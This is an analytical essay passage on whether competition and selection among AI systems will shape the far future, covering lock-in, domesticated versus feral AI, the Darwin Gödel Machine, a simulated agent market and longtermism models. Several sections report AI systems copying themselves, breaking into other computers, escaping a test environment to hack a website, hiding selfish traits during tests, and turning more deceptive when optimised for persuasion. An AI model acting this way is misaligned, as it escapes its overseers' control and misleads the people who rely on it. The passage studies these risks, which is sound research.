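How long each halt lasts matters more for the far future than whether competition ever stops. Suppose competition lasts 10,000 years on average before some authority halts it, and each halt lasts 1,000 years on average. Competition then takes up about 91% of the long run. If halts last 100,000 years on average, it takes up about 9%.

But 9% of a million years is still about 90,000 years, and a rare type with a 1% advantage needs only about 35,000 years to take over, at 25 years per generation. An authority that merely freezes the mix of types therefore only delays selection. The claim that competition will continue is seriously weakened only if a halt is close to permanent (lock-in).

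Human institutions change partly because leaders die, their successors disagree with them, and written rules preserve only some of what the founders meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think institutions run by such systems could pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

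Such an institution would have to remember its goals. Instead of relying on a written constitution, it could store whole artificial minds and ask them how the founders' values apply to a new case. Error correction could keep these minds unchanged. Suppose there are seven copies, each bit in each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping in a given year, and once a year a machine resets every bit to the majority value. Each year, the chance that the majority is wrong for a given bit is about 35 in a trillion trillion. For a mind of a trillion bits, the chance of any lasting error in a million years is about one in 29,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

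Keeping the goals themselves is harder, because an agent has to learn, and learning may change them. An AI system might avoid this by storing its goals separately from its knowledge. But humans seem to store theirs as a mixture of intuitions and habits of thought, and AI systems might too.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy from storage for each important decision, reset its workers often, and let many systems with different backgrounds vote. Voting would correct for random drift. If each of 101 systems has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, there is almost no chance that most of them have. But if the same experience misleads all of them, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. To prevent this, the institution could keep its systems away from anything that might mislead them, and in the extreme case halt philosophy or all technical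 progress.

The institution would also need to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues consider one that already dominates the world economically and militarily. It would have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into unclaimed space. The main remaining threats would be aliens, the exhaustion of usable energy, and a disaster affecting the whole universe.

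This argument is about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone would want to do it. The argument also assumes that people will learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) is more sceptical. It treats unchangeable guardrails as unrealistic for AI systems that interact flexibly with people and with each other, though this is the author's strong feeling, not a result. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, a writer who believes this century may be the most important in history calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

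Lock-in could happen without a conqueror. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how advanced AI might let people or countries make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. A global government with no rivals could then keep its constitution for an extremely long time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might stabilise even without a plan if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, and AI systems could serve any goal equally well. In Harris's model, locked copies take over without any institution.

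### Competing without changing one's values

Competition could also go on forever without affecting what agents value. Assadi traces one argument for this to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013. If agents with different long-term aims can all use the same strategies (the strategy-stealing assumption), selection would favour patience but no particular aim.

This effect can be strong among investors. Suppose two equally rich families earn 5% a year on their wealth, and one reinvests everything while the other spends enough that its wealth grows only 3% a year. After 500 years the patient family is about 15,000 times richer, whatever it plans to do with the money.

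Animals haven't evolved this way, but future agents might differ for two reasons. Animals don't plan centuries ahead, so evolution had to give them direct urges to eat and reproduce. And parents can't hand down their values exactly, so even a very patient person has little control over what her great-grandchildren want. Machines might plan well and copy their values perfectly.

Patient groups aren't necessarily good, though. Religious and political fanatics also care about the distant future, and some are more willing to seize power than people who worry about making an irreversible mistake. Suppose a fanatical movement starts at a hundredth of the size of a generous one but grows by 12% a generation instead of 10%. It would catch up after about 256 generations. So even if selection favours patience alone, the future depends on which patient groups exist and how fast each grows.

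A deeper problem is that patient agents must ensure that their successors share their values, which may take resources. Bostrom's music lovers can put off their music for a thousand years only if the minds they design in the meantime still love music. Rivals that would accept any successor in power don't need to check this.

The table gives a made-up example. The last column shows how the number of music lovers changes with each redesign, compared with rivals that don't check.

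| Checking by music lovers | Cost of checking | Successors that stop loving music | Relative growth per redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 0.950 |
| Moderate | 1% | 0.5% | 0.985 |
| Complete | 3% | 0% | 0.970 |

The music lovers do best with moderate checking, which means accepting some drift in their values. Even then, their odds against the rivals fall by 1.5% with every redesign. After 20 redesigns they still have about 74% of their original odds, but after 1,000 they have less than a three-millionth of them.

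Careful agents' handicap grows with each redesign they have to check, but not with exact copies, which need no checking. If technology matures after a few dozen redesigns, careful agents may keep most of their share of resources. If new designs keep appearing, or colonists keep reaching places that reward a new kind of mind, the handicap keeps growing. It would be largest at a frontier, where a careless agent can adopt a powerful new design immediately and take resources while a careful one is still deciding whether to pursue them.

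The successors of careless agents may not stay careless, so a complete model would have to include drift both toward and away from carelessness, and nobody knows the rates.

If values keep drifting, no aim stays dominant, whether good or bad. Music lovers would lose out, and so would an AI that wanted to turn every galaxy into paperclips.

### How bad a fully competitive world would be

Assadi points out that being good and being good at competing are different properties, so it would be strange if they always went together. But competition did much to shape the present world, which contains many good things. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

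One reason to expect the worst is that selection favours whatever helps in competition, even if other valuable things are lost. Suppose that among present designs, the minds that enjoy themselves tend to work better. Selection for good work will at first increase enjoyment too. But it will also favour any new design that works as well and uses no resources on enjoyment, and such a design will probably appear within a million years if it is possible. A link between happiness and productivity today therefore gives us little reason to expect happiness to last. We would need to know whether any mind could do the work without it.

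Competition may not eliminate consciousness. A mind that has to outwit its rivals probably needs a model of the world, a model of itself, and some way to examine its own thinking. Consciousness may come with these abilities, in which case competition can't remove it without removing the intelligence. But consciousness may instead depend on how brains happen to produce these abilities, and then a more efficient design could do without it.

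Pleasure and beauty are less likely to survive competition. Competitors would sometimes get what they want, which might bring them pleasure, but an agent can pursue a goal without any obvious need to enjoy reaching it. Selection also doesn't reliably produce beauty, since it produced the tapeworm as well as the swallow's wing.

Beren Millidge made a more hopeful case in his *Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025). Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean with few separate niches, but no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes common, the others gain by evolving ways to counter it, so competition tends to produce variety. Millidge also argued that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved because groups that cooperate are stronger than individuals who fight one another.

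The earlier contest between cooperators and exploiters shows when this works. If two agents meet only once, exploiting always earns more points: four instead of three against a cooperator, and one instead of zero against another exploiter. But suppose the agents meet again with probability d after each meeting, and cooperators never again cooperate with an agent that has exploited them. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 3 / (1 − d) points on average, and exploiting earns 4 + d / (1 − d). Cooperating is better if d is above one-third.

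Millidge listed conditions for values like ours to evolve, including roughly equal power, good memory and trades that benefit both sides. AI systems might not meet them. One system could become stronger than all the others together, or systems could merge instead of trading. They might also be clever enough to calculate in every case whether cheating would benefit them, and then they would not need rules such as "do not steal". They might still behave peacefully, but only while they calculated that peace was better for them.

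This kind of cooperation also protects only those who can reward help or punish harm. Powerful AI systems might be fair to one another but have no reason to be kind to biological humans, or to simple digital minds that suffer but can't retaliate.

Some competitive futures could be worse than a future with no one in it. Assadi mentions more joy in work and more fear of underperforming among the changes that competition might cause in digital minds. Either could make a worker more productive, but a world full of frightened workers would be terrible, while a world full of joyful ones might be very good. We can't tell from selection theory which to expect. Wars might also continue, even if most of the inhabitants had lives worth living.

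The value claim also depends on what would happen otherwise. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a global totalitarian state. Its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere, and they could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them stay in power. A competitive world with a wide variety of minds could be better than that.

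### Which disagreements evidence could settle

People could learn some of the relevant facts within decades. Engineers can retrain and redesign AI systems many times and check whether the descendants still pursue the original goals. Such tests could show that AI systems lose their goals quickly, but not that they would keep them for a million years. If 1,000 redesigns go by without a change of goals, the usual 95% upper bound on the chance of a change is about 0.3% per redesign. At that rate, a lineage would have a 95% chance of at least one change over the next 1,000 redesigns.

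Governments may also find out whether they can inspect one another's AI systems well enough to trust a treaty. Their ability to do so would directly affect the chance of strong coordination, and probably whether countries would ever agree to a world government.

Whether defence beats attack in space is partly a question of physics. Long before any interstellar war, researchers could work out how fast probes can travel, how much energy an attack across light years would take, and perhaps whether a weapon could destroy everything around it and leave nothing to defend. But they couldn't list the weapons that a much more advanced civilisation would invent. Astronomers might also discover aliens, whom Finnveden and colleagues count among the few threats to a dominant institution, but failing to find any would do little to settle whether that threat exists.

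Other disagreements will probably last. Whether anyone will set up a permanent institution depends on choices people have not yet made. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so people might live among digital minds for centuries and still disagree about whether those minds feel anything. Even people who agreed about what the inhabitants of a competitive world would feel might disagree about whether that world was much worse than a peaceful one with a thousandth as many people.

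## Early signs of selection among AI systems

One argument that these forecasts can be checked is that selection among AI systems has already begun. Companies copy the systems that sell and drop the rest. If competition will favour deceitful or joyless agents over a million years, it may already favour them slightly, and researchers could look for that effect. A precursor is a present-day observation offered as evidence about selection in the far future.

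Since 2025, two groups have argued about whether AI systems show any precursors of uncontrolled selection. Boudry and Friederich think that people still breed AI systems, much as they breed dogs. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that AI development is gradually moving towards evolution that nobody controls. Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves freely would be dangerous. Müller's group proposes a ban on releasing such systems, and Boudry supports it.

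### Domesticated and feral AI

Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and that selection will therefore tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, grant that AI development meets the conditions in a minimal sense, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. On this reading, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection, in which nobody picks the parents.

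Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from varied copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. An AI system would become feral if it began copying itself without supervision, as a computer virus does.

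Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Breeders have made fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the traits of a domesticated population depend on what its breeders want, so selection alone is no reason to expect selfishness.

They also doubt that evolutionary theory fits AI development closely. Like Harris, they point to the large, deliberate changes between generations. They add that AI companies borrow ideas from rivals, so the lines of descent mix.

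A clever AI might work out which traits its developers select against and hide them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so selection hasn't explained where the selfishness came from. Selection would explain it only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers never noticed in time to select against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. There is a possible reason in Harris's model, in which any deception that wins computing power from human judges spreads along with real usefulness. But the model assumes that programs can gain by deceiving their judges, and experiments are needed to measure how much they can gain in practice.

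### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (PNAS, April 2026), introduced the breeder and ecosystem scenarios for AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Humans control which systems reproduce in the breeder scenario but not in the ecosystem scenario, much as with domesticated and feral AI. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether humans control which current systems reproduce.

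Tierra is a computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites appeared, then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either. Tierra shows that blind selection can produce selfish replicators in software, but it ran in a closed environment and its programs were tiny.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domesticated animals is falsely reassuring. They argue that farmers selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have little effect on whether people can control an animal, while AI developers select for intelligence, which narrows the gap in intelligence that lets people stay in control.

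Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and at more length on his own site. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and that the programs now far outplay any grandmaster without being harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

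Chess programs are a weak comparison because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note, a chess program doesn't know what it is or how people trained it. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to build systems that do know these things, because such systems will be more powerful, and those are the systems that could learn to behave well only during tests.

Boudry's figure for the number of generations is also a guess. In a later essay he writes of millions of rounds of selection rather than thousands. At one generation a day, 5,000 generations take about 14 years and 5 million take about 14,000 years. That difference matters a lot for Hendrycks's forecast about the coming decades but very little for a forecast about the next million years.

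AI systems may also change in ways that animals and Tierra's programs could not. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian change (selection among existing variants) from Lamarckian change, in which later systems inherit what earlier ones learned, and from agent-directed change, in which agents decide where to search for improvements. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming", partly because AI can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Speed brings the danger closer, but design also makes the result harder to forecast from selection alone, because if agents choose their successors' traits, the outcome depends on those agents' goals.

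### Open models and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can copy and alter the model. Müller and colleagues argue that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying is easy and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A firm may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal may select for the ability to attack.

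Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central programme, and owners with different tastes bred dogs as different as poodles and rottweilers. He thinks that having a variety of selectors makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. He compares people who might breed harmful AI to tobacco companies, whose addictive cigarettes come from a human desire for profit.

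This argument works for preferences that differ from one selector to the next. If half of all developers want a blunt assistant and half a polite one, average bluntness hardly changes. But nearly every developer pays for computing power and so has a reason to prefer a cheaper system. A shared preference like this can push a whole population in one direction without anyone directing it.

The other disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that tests each change instead. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write an altered version, and tries the new version on programming tasks. Because rewriting an agent is itself a coding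 task, agents that improve at programming can also get better at rewriting themselves.

Müller and colleagues count this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, SWE-bench (a set of software bugs to fix) and Polyglot (a set of coding challenges), so people still decide what counts as success. He is right, but the system already produces inherited variations automatically, which is one part of the ecosystem scenario. It stays in the breeder category because people choose its tests and its environment is closed.

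Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that would show whether an AI system contains an evolutionary loop: it can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, vary them, face some selection pressure, and reach outside resources such as web browsers or cloud computers. They count benchmarks as a selection pressure, so the Darwin Gödel Machine has at least four of the five even though humans run it. The list therefore measures how ready a system is to evolve, regardless of who does the selecting. They also want developers to record which prompts, memories and merged models descend from which, which would let researchers measure selection among AI agents directly, much as the Grants did with finches.

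### Self-copying and deception

PNAS also published a shortened version of Boudry's argument. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 experiment in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities would allow a move to the ecosystem scenario.

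They also argue that breeding itself can go wrong. People can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. If a system completes 10,000 test runs without a serious failure, the usual 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a system handling a million tasks a day would have about 300 serious failures daily.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, writes that farmers bred animals for millennia by judging them only by their outward traits. He argues that a moth with misleading wing markings has something at stake, because the markings affect how many copies of its genes survive. A deployed language model, he argues, has no such stake, because its future copies do not depend on how well it deceives anyone. He thinks models appear to deceive because they imitate human texts in which people deceive.

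The argument about copies is an empirical claim that could be false in particular markets. If a company replaces whichever advertising model sells less, and misleading advertisements sell more, then deceiving customers affects which model the company keeps, whether or not the model has a motive.

Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that followed from opposition to nuclear power. This exchange is about how to act under uncertainty and adds no evidence about selection.

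A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited a recent case in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The incident shows that agents can obtain access nobody granted them, which matters for how long people can keep control. The reader took it as proof that the line between domesticated and feral AI collapses, but it would be evidence of selection only if escaping agents left more descendants than others and passed on whatever made them escape.

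Boudry expects that someone will eventually release self-copying AI, by accident or on purpose. He also accepts that imperfect attempts to remove it would favour the copies that are hardest to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He then expects a long arms race, like the decades-long one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Neither side's expectation has yet been tested on a real feral population.

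### A market of twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on selection among AI agents, which ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round, all 20 agents had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

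Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. Another market had no fines but charged the agent one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. The experiment removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. It then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, asked the language model to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent, which inherited nothing else.

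The agents were not told the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could plan to exploit the market. The model that rewrote the prompts was not told the rule either.

The experiment also had a neutral condition without money. In each round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two other agents, also chosen at random. This condition shows how rewriting changes the prompts without selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

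| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 | Founding lineages left (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 6.7 |

Change came quickly because of the payment rules. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even if it is right 80% of the time. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units a round on average and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent breaks even if it writes 100 tokens, and an agent that writes 309 goes bankrupt in the fifth round.

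In markets where errors cost money, the surviving prompts included instructions to double-check calculations. Where tokens cost money, they included instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. This did not happen in any of the neutral runs.

The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition complicates the result, though it was not statistically significant after a correction for making twelve comparisons. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if only luck were at work, was 0.039 before the correction and 0.117 after it, and the usual limit is 0.05. With only ten runs, we can't tell whether the model tends to write more careful prompts whenever someone asks it to rewrite one.

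If rewriting itself raises accuracy, it may account for about half of the rise in the market with fines, because accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition and by 57 in that market. This effect would be the second term of the Price equation, a consistent difference between parents and copies. Final accuracy in the market with fines was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition. The market that charged for tokens gives much stronger evidence of selection, since accuracy there fell to 10% while the neutral drift, if it was real, was upward.

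### What was predictable and what wasn't

Anyone who knew the payment rules could have predicted that agents would make fewer errors where they were fined for errors, and write less where they were charged for tokens. The fines bankrupted agents that made too many mistakes, and the token charge bankrupted agents that wrote too much. These forecasts resemble the prediction that toads at an invasion front will travel farther.

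Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nobody had set a price on wrong answers. Language models do arithmetic better if they write out the steps, so a prompt that discourages writing also causes mistakes. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents that played at least one round, and 0.78 in the neutral condition alone. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, and selection on one changes the other.

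Pilgrim and colleagues chose accuracy and the number of tokens agents write because researchers already knew the two were linked. That made the direction of the change foreseeable, but its size was harder to predict. In the market with fines, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points as agents wrote 131 more tokens, or about 0.44 points per token. At that rate, the 149-token drop in the other market would have lowered accuracy by 65 points, which is impossible from a starting point of 37%.

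Other links between traits were unexpected. Pilgrim and colleagues note that when researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also behaved badly in many unrelated ways. A forecaster can use the rules of a competition to work out which trait it rewards, but she needs to know how the agents work inside to predict which other traits will change too.

Much of the claim about value depends on traits that selection doesn't reward directly. Bostrom's joyless workers earn more because they work without pause, and their joylessness would spread only if it goes along with constant work. Researchers could measure the link between accuracy and tokens in the experiment's language model, but nobody can measure the link between productivity and enjoyment in minds that don't exist yet.

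The experiment also counts against Boudry's view that harm from domesticated AI derives from human intentions, because nobody involved wanted wrong answers. But humans did set the prices, and the market with fines produced accurate agents. Breeders can correct an unwanted trait if they notice it and can penalize it. Pilgrim and colleagues warn that in some fields people can't check the answers, or don't.

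Other questions remain open because the markets ran for only 25 rounds. The market that charged for tokens replaced about two agents per round, so its population turned over only two and a half times. The population in the market with fines turned over less than once. In the final round of the token market, agents still wrote 160 tokens on average, well above the break-even point of 100, so their token use would probably have fallen further.

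The underlying model never changed, so selection could only find behaviour that a few sentences of instruction can bring out of Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could not produce a new kind of model that calculates correctly without writing anything down. In a market that priced both traits, such an innovation would break the link between them, and no experiment of this length could show how often such innovations occur.

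In the experiment, the agents did not trade, talk or compete for customers, and they had no way to copy themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as minimal and unrealistic, meant to show that this kind of selection can happen.

### Audiences and family trees

People also select AI systems for how well they persuade. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation increased even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

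The percentages are relative, so an increase of 188.6% could mean a rise from one false post in a hundred to about three, or from ten to about 29. As in the arithmetic market, pressure on one trait changed another, but here the change came from training, not from deceptive models leaving more copies. El and Zou's result makes it plausible that deception would spread if companies kept whichever model won the larger audience, and it is relevant to Boudry's claim that deceiving people gives a model no advantage.

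*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers often train a published model further for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning, and publish the result. Others compress a model or add to it. The links between original and modified models form family trees. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. The original has 18 direct descendants, but only two of them have descendants of their own.

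Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that accompany AI models, which include details such as licence, language and task. Models from the same family resembled each other more than models picked at random did, so descendants inherit traits in some sense. Surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Fine-tuned models that share a parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. If each child kept 90% of its parent's traits and changed the rest at random, two children would share only about 81% of those traits. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if developers tend to make the same changes. For example, models that listed many languages had descendants that listed only English, and documentation roughly halved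 in length from parent to child. About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent's, usually one with fewer restrictions, and sometimes apparently against the original terms.

Thousands of developers, working separately, moved their models in the same direction, which is some evidence against Boudry's argument that many breeders will select for different traits. However, none of the traits was selfish, and some of the change may have come from shared software tools that fill in the documentation automatically.

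The drift consists of differences between parent and child models, whereas selection would appear as differences in how many descendants models have. To detect selection, researchers would have to check, for example, whether models with permissive licences have more descendants than similar models with restrictive ones. Laufer and colleagues offer the pressures behind the drift as hypotheses. They also studied descriptions of the models instead of their weights, so a change in a listed language may not reflect a change in what the model can do.

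### Four tests for a precursor

An observation about present AI systems should meet four conditions before it counts as a precursor of selection in the far future:

1. Copies inherit the trait.
2. The trait increases the number of copies.
3. Humans did not choose the criterion for copying.
4. The observation is more likely if the far-future claim is true than if it is false.

The condition about human choice is needed because most far-future forecasts concern agents that people no longer control, while evidence from a breeder scenario mainly reflects what breeders want. The table applies the first three conditions to the main candidates.

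| Observation | Do copies inherit the trait? | Does it increase the number of copies? | Is the criterion free of human choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the market that charged for tokens | Yes, through the prompt | Yes, because short answers cost less | Partly: researchers priced tokens, but nobody chose wrong answers |
| Deception in El and Zou's models | Probably, since training changes the model itself | Not measured | No: researchers trained for audience approval |
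| Shift towards English on Hugging Face | Often | Not measured | No, though thousands of people chose separately |
| Better coding in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, through the code | Yes | No: people chose the tests |
| Self-copying in experiments | Probably, if the copy is exact | Yes, but nobody compared rival variants | Not applicable: no selection took place |

None of the candidates clearly meets all three conditions. The arithmetic market comes closest, and it suggests that the condition about human choice is too simple. People can choose the selection criterion and still get a trait that nobody chose, so a breeder scenario can have some of the unpredictability of an ecosystem.

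The remaining condition concerns probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that competition will favour AI systems that deceive people once people no longer control how those systems are copied. She then learns that models trained to win audiences become more deceptive. She thinks this result was 90% likely if the claim is true, but also 60% likely if it is false, because today's audiences reward exaggeration from human advertisers and politicians too.

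Out of 1,000 cases like this, the claim is true in 300, and she would see the result in 270 of them. It is false in the other 700, and she would see the result in 420 of those. The probability that the claim is true, given the result, is therefore 270 / (270 + 420), so the observation should raise her estimate from 30% to about 39%.

She would have learned more from the opposite result. If the models had not become more deceptive, the claim would have held in 30 of 310 cases, or about 10%. When people largely expect a result, seeing it can change a forecast only a little, but not seeing it can change the forecast a good deal.

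The increase is also smaller for the whole case for acting, which depends on the other claims as well. If she gives the continuation, value and leverage claims each a 70% chance, conditional on the claims before it, the probability that the whole case holds rises from about 10% to about 13%.

Two more results of the same kind would raise her estimate from 39% to 49% and then to 59% if each were independent of the others, but they probably aren't. Most experiments test similar language models trained on similar text, so a second experiment that finds deception may repeat the first. If she thought that, given the first result, the second was 95% likely when the claim is true and 90% likely when it is false, it would raise her estimate only from 39% to 40%.

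A stronger early sign would be AI systems that had spread for months on computers whose owners wanted them gone, while the lineages best at avoiding removal became more common. If this is 20% likely when the claim about uncontrolled competition is true and 2% likely when it is false, seeing it would raise the claim's probability from 30% to 81%. These likelihoods are guesses, but the observation would be informative because few people who reject the claim would expect it.

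The same test applies to reassuring evidence. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition among AI companies is a race towards better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. We would expect higher scores if breeding AI for docility works, but also if models are just getting better at passing tests. The second possibility is a concern because people can judge these systems only by their behaviour. If higher scores are 95% likely in the first case and 80% likely in the second, they are only weak evidence that breeding works.

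The evidence is even weaker for forecasts further into the future. An observation that is 50% likely if deceptive systems will dominate in twenty years, and 10% likely if they won't, would raise a 30% forecast to 68%. For a forecast a million years ahead, the same observation might be 50% likely if deceptive systems will dominate and 45% likely if they won't, because so much could happen in the meantime, whatever today's systems are like. It would then raise a 30% forecast to only 32%.

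## Whether present actions would change the outcome predictably

Stronger early signs of selection would support the claims that competition will continue and that it favours particular traits, but they would not show that anyone can change the result. The leverage claim holds only if some action available now has effects that last into the far future and we can tell beforehand whether those effects are good.

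A law could forbid AI agents to copy themselves unless a person approves each copy, much like the ban that both Boudry and Müller's group support. Such a law might slow harmful selection, but it might also give enormous power to whoever enforces it, or an advantage to whoever ignores it.

### How long effects last

If the ban's effects fade over time, it can't change the far future. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* reviews research on lasting effects to assess longtermism, the view that in a large class of decisions the best thing we can do is whatever is best for the long-term future.

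Researchers have had trouble finding events whose effects persisted. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects seem to have lasted for centuries. The plough may have changed how societies divide work between men and women, and the slave trade may have reduced trust in the African regions it hit hardest. Thorstad replies that some researchers dispute these findings, and that most of the events also had short-term effects of comparable importance.

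Thorstad gives three reasons why the far future should rarely decide what we do. First, the probability of an effect may fall faster than its size grows, which he calls "rapid diminution". If an action's possible long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than fifty is less than one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is negligible. Second, possible good and bad effects may cancel, and he uses "washing out" only for this. Third, people can choose only among the options they have thought of. Some way of spending $5,000 on preventing childhood blindness might greatly improve the far future, but a donor comparing half a dozen charities will probably never think of it.

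He allows exceptions. Since the 1990s an American programme, the Space Guard Survey, has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Asteroids of that size hit Earth about once in 600,000 years, and one of them might kill everyone. Extinction would be permanent, whereas the bomb damage faded, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. The copying ban differs on both counts, because a later government can repeal it and nobody can calculate its long-term effects.

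Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we can't be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead. For an action to make a difference at that distance, every link in a long causal chain has to hold. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, its chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in a thousand, and its chance of surviving a billion years is one in a number about three million digits long.

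The argument's strength depends on how likely the chain is to break, though. If the chain has only a 1% chance of breaking in each million years, it has a 99% chance of lasting a million years and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore much stronger against forecasts about the next billion years than about the next ten thousand, and he accepts that we should care about the next thousand.

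### Tarsney's model

Tarsney's model in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* centres on the rate at which later events erase the effects of an action. Suppose an action puts the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in. The difference lasts until an event erases it, and such events occur at an average rate of r per year.

An event can erase the difference an action makes by ending the better state, as when a government repeals the copying ban, or by bringing about the same state anyway. If governments would have passed the same ban fifteen years later, after a serious accident, then passing it now makes a difference for only fifteen years. Those years might still matter a great deal if something irreversible would otherwise have happened in them.

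If r is constant, the chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If the better state is worth v per year, the expected value of the difference is the sum of v × e^(−rt) over all future years, which comes to

v / r.

With r = 0.001, the action is worth 1,000 years of the better state, however long the future lasts.

| Rate r per year | Expected worth, in years of the better state | Chance the difference lasts 1,000 years | Chance it lasts a million years |
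|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
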